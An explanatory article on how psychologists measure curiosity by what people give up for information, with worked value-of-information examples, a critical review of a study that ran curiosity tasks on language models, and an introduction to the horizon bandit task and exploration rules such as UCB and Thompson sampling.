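# Do language models give up reward for information? What human curiosity experiments show when run on them

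## How psychologists measure curiosity by what people give up

Curiosity, the desire to learn something one does not yet know, is awkward to measure. People can say how curious they are without giving anything up, and animals cannot say at all. Psychologists have therefore often measured what participants will give up for information. The experimenter offers an answer in exchange for money, time, a token from a limited supply, or even a moment of pain, and records when the participant accepts.

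Since 2022, researchers have run versions of these experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can play a guessing game or choose between slot machines in text, and researchers can count its choices as they would a person's. Whether those choices show that it gives up reward for information depends on details of the experiment's design, most of which come from the human experiments.

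*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specific curiosity, the wish for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, the search for stimulation or relief from boredom. Experiments on what people will give up for an answer deal with specific curiosity.

The best-known theory of curiosity is the information-gap account. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a form of deprivation that sets in when a person notices a gap in what they know. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the word "gap" back to William James in 1890. Loewenstein added a claim about value to this older idea. If the gap feels like hunger, people should be willing to give something up for the missing information, as they would for food. The account also implies that curiosity peaks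 when a person knows a moderate amount, because a little knowledge makes them aspire to know more, which widens the gap, while a lot of knowledge closes it. Ady and colleagues find the term "information gap" too loose to turn into a program, and they partly replace it with the idea of a known unknown, something the learner can think about without yet knowing the answer. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues use a more formal theory, in which a person's well-being depends on their beliefs and on how much attention they give them.

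### Tokens and waiting time for trivia answers

In 2009 Kang, Hsu and colleagues, including Loewenstein, tested the account with trivia questions in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*. For each question, students at the California Institute of Technology guessed the answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and stated their confidence in the guess. They then saw the answer.

Nineteen students did this in a brain scanner, and their ratings followed the predicted hump. Write P for confidence, from 0 to 1, and measure curiosity in standard deviations from the student's own average. The best-fitting curve was then

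curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39 P + 4.77 P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) represents uncertainty about the guess, and it is largest when P is one half and zero when P is 0 or 1. On the curve, curiosity peaks at a confidence of about 46%, where it is roughly half a standard deviation above the student's average. It drops to almost 0.9 standard deviations below average when the student is certain of the answer.

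In a further experiment, with 50 questions, the researchers went beyond ratings and had students give up tokens or time to see the answers. Ten students received 25 tokens each and, after guessing, could spend one to see the answer at once. The tokens had no cash value, but there were only enough for half the questions, so seeing one answer meant going without another. Twenty other students had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for the answer after guessing, and could quit at any moment and move on without seeing it.

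Students in both groups gave up tokens or time more readily when they rated their curiosity higher. The link was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 students when each was analyzed separately, and each extra standard deviation of curiosity went with another 3.7 seconds of waiting. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence and uncertainty. Without that adjustment, students' token spending could have reflected only how sure they were of each guess. Curiosity ratings also predicted memory. In a separate group, twelve students came back 11 to 16 days later for a surprise test. Among the questions they had first got wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about.

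The students gave up less than it may seem. Leftover tokens were worth nothing at the end, so a student lost no reward by spending all 25. The token results show which answers the students wanted most, but not whether they would have given up money for any of them.

Waiting is closer to really giving something up, though waiting times can be hard to interpret. In an experiment from *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, people could ask for a trivia answer whenever they liked, and they took longer to ask when they were curious (4.2 seconds versus 3.1). They also looked at more hints. Apparently they wanted to work out the answer themselves. A delay shows what people will give up for an answer only if they have to wait to get it, as they did in Kang and colleagues' work.

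### What a piece of information is worth

Before we can treat giving up reward for information as a sign of curiosity, we have to know how much reward the information itself could bring. Information is instrumental if it can improve a later choice and so increase expected reward. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a surgeon who requests a biopsy before deciding whether to operate. Information is non-instrumental if it cannot change any reward the chooser will receive, such as an early tip about a lottery result for someone who already holds a ticket and can't sell or change it.

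The value of information is the expected reward when choosing with the information, minus the expected reward when choosing without it. With a for an action, s for a signal and R for the reward,

value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[R | a, s] − maxₐ E[R | a]

The first part is the average reward when the chooser sees the signal and then takes the best action, with each possible signal weighted by its probability. The part after the minus sign is the reward from the best action chosen without seeing the signal. Leaving aside anything given up to get the signal, the difference is never negative, because the chooser can always ignore the signal.

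Suppose a ball is in one of two equally likely boxes, and a correct guess earns 10 points. A blind guess earns 5 points on average. If a signal points to the correct box 80% of the time, a player who follows it earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, so the signal is worth 3 points. Someone who cares only about points should give up 2 points to see it, but not 4. A player who does give up 4 either wants something besides points or has made an error. If the player must lock in the guess before the signal arrives, the average score is 5 with or without it, so giving up even one point for the signal needs an explanation other than a better score.

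A signal can be worthless even when the player has yet to guess. Suppose the ball has an 80% chance of being in the left box and the signal is the same as before. Without the signal, the player picks the left box and averages 8 points. If the signal points left, left is still the best guess. If it points right, it exactly cancels the initial odds, so the boxes are equally likely and switching gains nothing. With the signal, the player knows more about where the ball is but still averages 8 points.

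Expected information gain puts a number on that extra knowledge. It is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a question or sample is expected to bring. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. Then

expected information gain = H(before) − Σₛ P(s) · H(after s)

With two equally likely boxes, the player starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The signal leaves the player 80% sure, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, an information gain of 0.28 bits. If the player has to lock in a guess before seeing the signal, the gain is still 0.28 bits, but the signal's value falls from 3 points to zero. If the left box is 80% likely from the start, the gain is 0.18 bits and the value is again zero.

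So the information a choice provides can be completely unrelated to the points it earns. Buyalskaya and Camerer, in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, note that researchers most commonly model curiosity with entropy, and the same calculation can score the questions in a question game ("Asking questions under a limited budget"). But a player who asks highly informative questions may care only about winning. In many games, information also helps players earn more. In the slot-machine task ("Choosing the less-known slot machine"), for example, trying an unfamiliar machine can raise later winnings. To isolate curiosity, an experimenter has to offer information that doesn't increase the player's reward.

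### Paying for early news of a lottery

Bennett and colleagues offered participants information that they could not use to make any decision. Each trial was a lottery that paid 20 Australian cents or nothing, with even odds, and participants knew that the outcome was already fixed. Before seeing it, they chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over one by one, each red or black. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours had no connection with the lottery.

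The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents. The experimenters deducted this from the winnings only if the lottery paid out, so nobody could end a trial below zero. In the terms of the two-box game, the informative cards removed a full bit of uncertainty but had a value of zero, because seeing them could not increase a participant's winnings. Prices of 1, 3 and 5 cents lowered the expected payoff from 10 cents to 9.5, 8.5 and 7.5 cents.

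Eighty people took part, forty in each of two experiments, and they kept what they won. In the experiment where each card took three seconds, participants chose the informative set on 43.95% of trials and gave up 2.87% of the available winnings. In the other, where each card took between one and five seconds, they chose it on 42.89% of trials and gave up 2.75%, and they chose it slightly more often when the information came faster. These averages include both free and priced trials. When the information was free, participants chose it significantly more than half the time, and the share fell with each rise in price. Someone who bought at every price would have given up 11.25% of the winnings. The average participant gave up about a quarter of that, or around 30 cents over an hour.

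That is a small sum, and the statistical test behind it doesn't rule out mistakes. Bennett and colleagues showed that the share of purchases was above zero at every price, but participants had only two seconds to respond, and the key for each option changed between trials. Some admitted afterwards to pressing the wrong key, which also pushes the share above zero. The stronger evidence comes from fitting models to each person's choices, with an allowance for such slips. In one model, only money had value. The other also discounted each stage of a trial by a factor of e^(−kH), where H is the remaining entropy about the lottery and k is a number fitted to the individual. At k = 0, it reduces to the money-only model. The second model fit better for 37 of the 40 participants in the experiment with the fixed card speed. It also fit better overall when the researchers excluded the free trials.

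The design also addresses some other explanations. If people had bought information to learn how the task worked, their purchases should have fallen over time, but they stayed level over seven blocks of trials. People might also have found the meaningless cards dull and stopped watching. The experimenters reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by occasionally turning up a white X and docking a dollar from anyone who failed to press a key in time, which gave people a reason to watch both sets.

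The payments do not reveal the motive. Bennett and colleagues describe it as a dislike of drawn-out uncertainty, but they also show that rewriting their model with a bonus for each bit gained gives equivalent predictions. Another possible motive is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to good news, which *Curiosity or savouring* contrasts with curiosity. Savouring is unlikely to be the only motive, because in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, people looked up what would have happened had they chosen differently, even though finding out led to negative emotions. Mice will give something up for advance news of a drink of water, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, and they choose the news more often when the wait is longer, which fits a dislike of uncertainty.

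In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would accept pain, a larger sacrifice than a few cents, for information. Forty people watched coin flips that each paid one of two amounts. To learn which amount they had won, they had to accept a burst of heat on the forearm. They received the money either way, and refusing the heat did not speed up the session. Participants accepted less often as the pain rose, but they took even the high level, about 46°C on average, in nearly half of the trials. They accepted more often when the two amounts were further apart. A coin flip carries one bit of information whatever the amounts are, so people were responding to the money at stake as well as to the amount of information. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* reports the same pattern with payments instead of pain.

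### Free looks, budgets and prices

Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, proposed three conditions for calling an animal curious. It must give up reward for information, the information must have no immediate strategic benefit, and the amount of reward it gives up must vary with the information available. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2023), in *Comparative curiosity*, consider this too strict for most settings. An ape that tries an unfamiliar food gives up no reward and learns something it can use later, so it would not count as curious, however eagerly it explores. They prefer to count any exploration aimed at reducing uncertainty, which is sensible for their purpose of comparing apes with children. The stricter conditions are the right ones for testing whether someone gives up reward for information, and much then depends on how the chooser has to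 give up that reward.

Taking free information is the weakest evidence of curiosity. If the information is useful, a chooser who only wants points will take it. In the two-box game, for example, a free signal before the guess is worth 3 points. If the information is useless, a faint preference is enough to explain taking it, and so is a habit of pressing whichever button does something.

When people spend from a budget to see answers, as with the tokens in Kang and colleagues' study, each answer they see leaves them with less to spend on others. Their spending therefore shows how they rank the answers, which can reveal a lot about what makes people curious. It doesn't show how much reward they would trade for information, because the tokens buy nothing else. If people could cash in unspent tokens, the same task would measure how much they give up to see an answer.

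The amount of reward people give up for information indicates how much they value it. A participant who knowingly accepts the 5-cent price in the lottery task gives up 2.5 cents on average, so early news must be worth at least that much to them. To measure curiosity this way, researchers must subtract the information's instrumental value, meaning how much it helps people earn, and people are poor at calculating that value. Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, ran a laboratory game in which school A paid 30 Australian dollars and school B paid either 40 or 10, with equal odds. Players could pay to learn which amount B offered. This knowledge is worth 5 dollars to a player sure of a place at A, since it raises the expected payment from 30 to 35, but nothing to a player with no chance at A. Participants strayed from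 the best policy even when the experimenters told them their chances of admission.

People who overpay for useful information may therefore be miscalculating its value. *Real or bogus* cites experiments on school choice, jury voting and auctions in which participants tended to buy too much information. Any price is too high for useless information, so there is less to miscalculate, although a participant may still misunderstand the rules and think the information will help. In the same study, 55% of participants would pay something to learn which lottery had set their earnings, even though they could not use the information.

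The payment also has to be real. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, 227 people imagined being locked in a room for an hour with a possible outcome waiting outside, such as a 90% chance of winning $1,000. They said whether they would pay $100 to learn the outcome at the start of the hour, but nobody actually had to pay. Bennett and colleagues distrust such answers because people choose differently when the money is imaginary. A similar doubt applies to points in a text game, which are often all a language model can give up.

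## Revealing the missing letters: a guessing game where the answer is free

*Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version of Kang and colleagues' trivia task, in which students guessed an answer and then decided whether to see it. The models guessed words with missing letters instead of answering trivia questions. They also chose between two submarine windows, chatted with a stranger and filled in a curiosity questionnaire. The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and six smaller ones. All nine are well behind today's leading models.

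They concluded that models can behave much as curious people do, but that this behaviour does not reflect an intrinsic trait of curiosity. Their preprint, *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used largely the same data but reported that models had a stronger thirst for knowledge than people.

### The missing-letter game

In the word game, a model sees a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing and tries to complete it to earn a bonus. For example, E--E-TI-N is "exception". The researchers don't tell the model if its guess is wrong, but they ask whether it needs to check the correct answer. The model picks one of four replies, from "Very need, tell me the answer now" to "No need, I know the answer". The game uses 60 words, and each model sees each word ten times.

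In the preprint, Wang and colleagues report that models asked for the answer in 70% to 80% of cases, while people asked in 37.8%. The published version gives these results only in a chart.

It is unclear whether the models gave anything up, because the published paper gives two accounts of whether looking at the answer reduces the reward. In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that revealing the answer has no effect on any external reward, and they treat a request to see it as a sign of an intrinsic desire to reduce uncertainty. Yet in their prompt, they warn the model that it will lose part of its bonus if it looks, and they describe the same deduction in their appendix. They may mean that the bonus existed only in the text of the game.

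If the answer was free, the requests are weak evidence of curiosity. If a model believed the warning, it accepted a loss, but the prompt gives no amount and the researchers did not vary the penalty. The requests therefore don't measure how much the information was worth, unlike the purchases in Bennett and colleagues' lottery task.

A model that believed the warning might also have looked in order to earn more, because the published prompt doesn't rule out changing the guess afterwards. Suppose the bonus is 10 points, looking deducts 2, and the model has a 20% chance of being right. Keeping the guess without looking earns 2 points on average, while looking and then correcting the guess earns 8. Looking has no instrumental value only if the guess is final.

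The available replies also mix the wish to know the answer with confidence in the guess, two things that Kang and colleagues measured separately. Both ways of declining include some claim to know the answer; the milder one is "Not very need, I may know the answer". A model that is unsure of its guess but has no interest in the word therefore has no suitable reply. An illustration in the preprint shows the reply "No need, I don't care", but it is missing from the prompt in the appendix. The models may have had good reason to doubt their guesses, since the same illustration shows "election" and "expectation" as attempts at "exception", and neither has nine letters.

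A model might ask for the answer to check its work. The prompt encourages this, since it warns that the guess may be wrong and then asks whether the model needs to "check". Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues, in *Curiosity*, found that people who had answered a general-information question correctly lost nearly all their curiosity once they learned that they were right. They had mostly still wanted to know whether their answer was correct. To separate this from an interest in the word itself, researchers could tell a model that its guess was wrong before offering to show the word. A model that only wanted to know whether it had guessed correctly would then have no reason to ask for the word.

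Models could also be asking for the answer because companies train them to be cooperative and the game offers nothing else. Bennett and colleagues' participants chose between informative and meaningless cards, so a tendency to go along with the experimenter favoured neither. A similar control for the word game would offer something just as easy to accept but uninformative, such as another look at the incomplete word. If models also accepted that 70% of the time, their requests for the answer would be little evidence of curiosity. Wang and colleagues guarded against some quirks of wording by varying the verbs, the order of the scale and the language of their prompts, but every version still offered only the answer.

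The comparison with people is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues took their human figures from earlier psychology studies and do not report whether the people in the word game faced the same deduction. In the human version, curiosity depended on how many letters were missing and how unsure people were of the word. The preprint's figure of 70% to 80% combines words missing two letters with words missing four. Models asking more often when they knew less would have been better evidence than a high overall rate, because a habit of accepting offers would not produce that difference, although checking their work could.

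### Fish behind two windows

The submarine game is set at the bottom of the sea, where the model picks one of two windows to watch fish through. A display beside each window shows a single type of fish that might appear, two to six possible types, or just a question mark. The pairs of windows in later rounds depend on the model's earlier choices, and its score is the total uncertainty of the windows it picks.

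The information in this game has no use, because neither the fish nor the choice of window affects any reward. If a window could show any of three types of fish with equal probability, looking through it gives 1.58 bits of information. Six equally likely types give 2.58 bits, and a single type gives none. A model that seeks information for its own sake should therefore tend to choose the window whose fish is harder to predict.

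In the preprint, Wang and colleagues report that all the models chose uncertain windows less often than people did. Llama 3 came closest, at 15% below the human sample, while InternLM3 showed very little tendency to pick uncertain windows.

Wang and colleagues classify this task as thrill seeking. In their questionnaire, that term means a willingness to take physical, financial or other risks for new experiences. Looking through a window at an unknown fish involves no such risk. The game comes from Jirout and Klahr, who designed it to study children's scientific curiosity. Developmental psychologists use it to measure how much uncertainty a child prefers.

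The label affects how to read the paper's main finding. Labelling the game as thrill seeking makes the result fit the view that models eagerly seek information but are cautious. If the game measures curiosity, as its designers intended, models appear more curious than people in one task and less curious in another.

However, the window results are no easier to interpret than the word results. The example prompt in the preprint describes one window as offering "more unexpected surprises" and the other as having "a higher certainty", then asks the model to choose by its actual feelings. A model might pick certainty because it sounds like the responsible choice. But in the accompanying example, the reason given for choosing the safer window is a higher probability of seeing a fish the model likes, which has little to do with caution. The human figures probably come from children, given the game's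 origin, and there is little reason to expect a chatbot and a child to respond alike to the promise of a surprise.

### Ten rounds with a stranger

In the social curiosity test, each model chatted for ten rounds with a stranger played by another language model. (The two versions name this other model as Grok-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in different places.) The stranger had one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, chosen at random, and dropped hints about it. The model did not know during the chat that it would later have to guess the type. Its score was the number of questions it asked about the stranger's personal information.

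According to the preprint, GPT-4o and Gemini showed more social curiosity than people on this measure. Gemma, InternLM and the Qwen models showed about as much as people, and DeepSeek and Llama showed slightly less. Wang and colleagues do not give the counts in the text.

They included only conversations in which the model guessed the type correctly, to avoid rewarding it for asking many irrelevant questions. But asking about someone is a good way to learn their personality, so this filter probably favours conversations with many questions. It may also leave very few conversations to count, because they repeated the experiment only ten times.

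The human side of the comparison is even harder to interpret. The task is based on Hartung and Renner's *Social Curiosity and Interpersonal Perception* (2011), in which 182 people talked in pairs for about ten minutes. Each person rated their partner's social curiosity on a ten-item scale. People with higher ratings judged their partner's extraversion and openness more accurately, which may be why the model version includes a personality guess. But a rating can't be compared directly with a number of questions. Wang and colleagues write that psychology lacks a behavioural protocol for measuring an individual's social curiosity, and they don't explain where their human question counts come from.

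Not every question is a sign of curiosity, either. People often ask "How was your day?" just to be polite. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) provides a taxonomy that separates curious questions from other kinds in real conversations with chatbots ("Asking questions under a limited budget").

### What models report about their own curiosity

The questionnaire is the revised Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale (5DCR). In *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)*, Grüning and Lechner (2022) call it the most comprehensive curiosity inventory available. Despite its name, the scale covers six facets, with four statements for each. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

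Joyous exploration is enthusiasm for new experiences and knowledge. Deprivation sensitivity is frustration at an unsolved problem, which is close to Loewenstein's account of curiosity. Stress tolerance is the ability to cope with the anxiety of new situations. Overt social curiosity is actively finding out about other people, and covert social curiosity is an interest in them without direct contact.

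The average ratings were as follows.

| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking | Overt social | Covert social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 4.88 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 | 6.01 | 5.53 |
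| Llama3-8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 3.75 | 4.18 | 5.28 | 3.60 |
| Gemma3-12B | 6.75 | 6.23 | 3.98 | 4.58 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| InternLM3-8B | 5.58 | 5.58 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 5.80 | 4.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.25 | 5.60 | 4.18 | 4.40 | 5.50 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.03 | 4.93 | 3.88 | 4.32 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.65 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 4.60 | 4.10 |

Every model scored at or above the human average on joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity, and below it on stress tolerance and thrill seeking. The high scores are not surprising, because a chatbot trained to sound helpful and positive would probably agree with questionnaire statements such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn" whether or not it ever sought out information. The 2018 scale that the 5DCR revises, reproduced in CIC's *Curiosity Assessment*, has similar statements.

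Some of the numbers may be unreliable. In the published paper's chart of standardized differences from the human average, GPT-4o and DeepSeek score 0.44 and 0.30 standard deviations above people on thrill seeking, but the table of averages and the text both put them below people. It is also unclear how many times the questionnaire was run. The preprint reports ten runs and the published version reports 100, but all the averages and standard deviations are identical.

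To check whether the ratings hang together, Wang and colleagues calculated McDonald's omega, a standard measure of a questionnaire's internal consistency. For a facet with k statements,

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ]

Here λᵢ is how strongly statement i is linked to whatever the statements have in common, θᵢ is the variance in its ratings that this common factor does not explain, and the sums run over the k statements. If all four statements in a facet have λ = 0.8 and θ = 0.36, omega is 10.24 / 11.68, or about 0.88. If they have λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.75, omega is 4 / 7, or about 0.57. Researchers commonly consider a scale reliable if its omega is at least 0.8.

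The human sample passed this threshold on all six facets, with values from 0.80 to 0.90. The six models for which Wang and colleagues report omega passed it in only 11 of 36 cases. Gemini never passed it, with values from 0.29 to 0.61. GPT-4o's values ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. DeepSeek's omega for joyous exploration was 1.00, but it gave the top rating every time, and omega isn't meaningful when the ratings don't vary.

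### From human-like patterns to "no intrinsic trait"

Wang and colleagues treated low omega values in the preprint as a reason to distrust the questionnaire and rely on behaviour instead, but in the published version they treat nearly the same values as evidence that the models have no stable motivation behind their answers. They also added an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, in which they tested the effect of a persona and traced the ratings through the model's layers.

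The persona was a short instruction placed before the questionnaire, such as "You are a curious student" or "Role play as a human with no emotions". These instructions substantially changed the model's ratings on all six facets.

The researchers examined the layers with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the result into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer to see what the model would have answered had it stopped there. The curiosity score stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last four. The persona also changed which layers produced high scores.

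Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent curiosity comes from imitating human text and from safety training. They cite the uneven profile (strong information seeking, weak thrill seeking), the low consistency and the effect of personas. They may well be right, but none of this evidence shows that the models lack a curiosity trait.

An uneven profile is normal in people. Psychologists gave the questionnaire separate facets because someone can love learning and hate risk.

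The omega values are weaker evidence than they look, because omega depends on differences between respondents. In a human sample, it is high when people who agree strongly with one statement also agree strongly with the others. For each model, the respondents are repeated runs of that same model. If a model's curiosity were perfectly steady, its ratings would vary between runs only by chance, so its ratings of the four statements in a facet would not rise and fall together, and omega would be close to zero. A low value could therefore mean either a very stable trait or no trait.

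The persona result shows that a brief instruction can change the ratings. But a curious person asked to play someone without emotions would also give different answers, and we would not conclude that they lacked curiosity. A better test would keep the model's persona the same and vary things that should not matter, such as the topic of the preceding conversation. It would also measure behaviour, since the persona experiment covered only the questionnaire.

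The layer analysis doesn't compare ratings with other kinds of answers. A rating is a digit that the model must eventually produce, and its answer to a sum or a geography question might also appear only in the last few layers. Earlier layers can also hold information in a form that the final step can't decode. The late rise shows when this model settles on a digit, but it would be evidence about curiosity only if other answers emerged earlier.

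The claim about safety training is also untested, since the study does not include the obvious check of comparing the same model before and after that training.

Two claims in the published paper are also in tension. Wang and colleagues first argue that the questionnaire and the behavioural tasks agree, and infer that models have "stable" profiles that go beyond surface features of the prompt. They then argue that the profiles are unstable and easy to change with a prompt. The agreement also depends partly on counting the window game as thrill seeking. If the game counts as information seeking instead, the models' high ratings for joyous exploration no longer match their preference for the predictable fish.

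These tasks do not establish that the models have a trait of curiosity. The word game does not clearly meet Wang and Hayden's conditions for curiosity, because the models may have given up nothing for the answer and may have been able to use it. Neither version of the paper reports a test of whether they asked more often when there was more to learn, either. The window game varies the amount of information, but the models give up nothing to see a fish.

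### Telling a model to be curious

The last part of the study tests whether acting curious helps models reason. Wang and colleagues told some models to behave like "a smart and curious student" and to ask and answer their own questions while solving problems. They compared this with an instruction to think step by step. On DetectBench, a test of piecing together clues hidden in a long text, GPT-4o-mini scored 38.2% with no special instruction, 42.8% with step-by-step thinking and 45.2% with self-questioning. On mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 59.5%, 63.7% and 65.8%.

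They also trained smaller models on examples of each style, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.3% on DetectBench before training, 54.5% after training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 64.0% after training on self-questioning.

These gains are useful, but curiosity is not the only possible explanation. The self-questioning answers were longer in every comparison. For GPT-4o-mini on DetectBench, they averaged 476 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 243 for step-by-step thinking, so the model had more text in which to work out its answer. In the training experiment, GPT-4o produced the self-questioning examples by rewriting the ordinary ones, so help from a stronger model may explain part of the improvement. A model that questions itself also receives no new information from outside, so it never has to choose whether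 to give up reward for information.

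## Choosing the less-known slot machine: from GPT-3 to thinking models

The word and window games leave it unclear whether the models gave up any reward. Slot machines make a better test, because a player often has to choose between earning more now and learning more. Suppose you know that one machine pays well, while another looks slightly worse but you have barely tried it. You would expect to earn more from the familiar machine on the next play. Trying the other might reveal that it is better, but that helps only if you have more plays left. Researchers call this the explore–exploit trade-off, and games that involve it are called bandit tasks, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine.

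The horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the standard version of the slot-machine task for separating different kinds of exploration. Early language models scored well on it but explored very little. Results from later studies conflict on whether models explore more in thinking mode.

### Four forced choices, then one or six free ones

In the horizon task, a player tries to win as much as possible from two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average, which the player does not know. Every game starts with four forced choices, in which the experimenter picks the machine. In games with equal information, the player tries each machine twice. In games with unequal information, the player tries one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and this number is called the horizon.

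Language models play the game through a text prompt. The prompt in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) lists the four payouts and asks the model to name a machine. In an example reproduced in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023), machine F has paid 51 dollars on its only play, while machine J has paid 39, 40 and 26. The prompt tells the model to maximize its winnings "within six additional rounds". Only that number indicates how long the game will last, so a model that doesn't use it can't adjust its play to the game's length.

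Researchers look mainly at the first free choice. Up to that point the experimenter has controlled what the player sees, so long and short games differ only in how many choices remain. After that, players control what they see, and they mostly play the machine that looks better, so the machine they know less about also tends to look worse. This makes it hard to tell whether they are avoiding low payouts or the unknown.

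The first free choice can also show what a player gives up. In the example above, the less-known machine F also looks better, so choosing it gives up nothing. But if the well-known machine has averaged 50 points and the less-known one gave 46 on its single play, choosing the less-known one gives up about 4 points. If this is the only free choice, the player has no chance to win them back.

With six choices, giving up points on the first one can raise the total. As a simplified example, suppose the familiar machine always gives 50 points, and the other is equally likely to be a machine that always gives 36 or one that always gives 56. A player who sticks with the familiar machine earns 300 points over six plays. A player who tries the other machine first earns an average of 46 points on that play, then stays with it if it gives 56 and otherwise goes back to the familiar one. The five remaining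 plays bring an average of 53 points each, for a total of 46 + 5 × 53 = 311. On average, the player gives up 4 points on the first play and gains 15 over the next five. With only one play left after the first, the expected gain would be 3 points, less than the 4 given up.

Information about a machine helps the player earn points later, so it is worth more when more choices remain. Even a player who cares only about points should therefore try the less-known machine more often in long games. Choosing the less-known machine when it looks worse and only one choice remains would be a better sign of curiosity. But most studies of models focus on the difference between long and short games, which tests whether a model gives up reward for information when the information is useful.

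### Two ways to explore

Players can explore in two ways. In directed exploration, they choose an option because they know less about it. In random exploration, their choices vary regardless of how much they know about each option, so they sometimes pick the one that looks worse. Random exploration keeps a player from settling too early on a machine that paid out well at first by chance.

Researchers measure directed exploration in games where the player has more information about one machine than the other. They take the share of first free choices that go to the less-known machine when six choices remain, and subtract the share when only one remains. The subtraction removes any habit that is equally strong in both cases, such as a preference for the letter F or a tendency to repeat the machine that has appeared most often. It also removes a constant preference for novelty, so a player who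 favors the less-known machine equally in both cases would score zero.

Random exploration shows up most clearly in games with equal information, where the player has tried each machine twice and has no more to learn from one than from the other. Researchers count how often the player chooses the machine with the lower average payout, and again compare long games with short ones.

More variable choices can also look like directed exploration. A common way to separate the two is to fit an equation such as

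P(less-known machine) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + A) / N))

Here D is the less-known machine's average payout minus the other's. A is the information bonus, the number of points the player in effect adds to the less-known machine's average. N is the decision noise, and the higher it is, the less choices depend on the payouts. If D is −4, A is 0 and N is 4, the player chooses the less-known machine 27% of the time. Doubling the noise raises this to 38%, even though the information bonus is still 0. To tell noise from a bonus, researchers include games in which the less-known machine has the higher average payout. In those games, extra noise makes players choose it less often, while a bonus makes them choose it more often.

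People explore in both ways. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined horizon-task data from 1,392 participants, covering more than 1.2 million trials. Both the information bonus and the decision noise were higher in long games.

### UCB and Thompson-style rules

Computer scientists have designed rules for bandit tasks that correspond roughly to these two kinds of exploration. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a form of directed exploration. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average and plays the machine with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used UCB as one of the algorithms against which they compared people and models. In the version in their supplement, the algorithm plays every machine once and from then on chooses the one with the highest value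 of

average payout + s × √(2 log f(t) / n)

where s is the estimated spread of the machine's payouts, n is how often the algorithm has played it, and f(t) increases with the number of rounds so far. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm plays a machine more. All else being equal, playing it four times as often halves the bonus.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each machine, the player randomly draws a plausible value for its true average payout, based on the results so far, and plays the machine with the highest draw. When the player knows little, the draws vary widely, so the player often chooses the machine that looks worse.

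In the earlier example, the familiar machine looks like 50 points after three plays and the less-known one looks like 46 after one. If their payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points and the player has no other information, the uncertainty about the average is 8/√3, or about 4.6 points, for the familiar machine and 8 points for the less-known one. A rule that adds twice the uncertainty to the average gives the less-known machine 46 + 16 = 62 and the familiar one 50 + 9.2 = 59.2, so it always chooses the less-known machine here. Thompson sampling chooses the less-known machine about 33% of the time. If both uncertainties were half as large and the averages stayed the same, it would do so 19% of the time.

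Researchers can work backwards from a player's choices to see which rule they resemble. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives an equation from the psychologist Samuel Gershman for this purpose:

P(machine 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂U + w₃V/TU)

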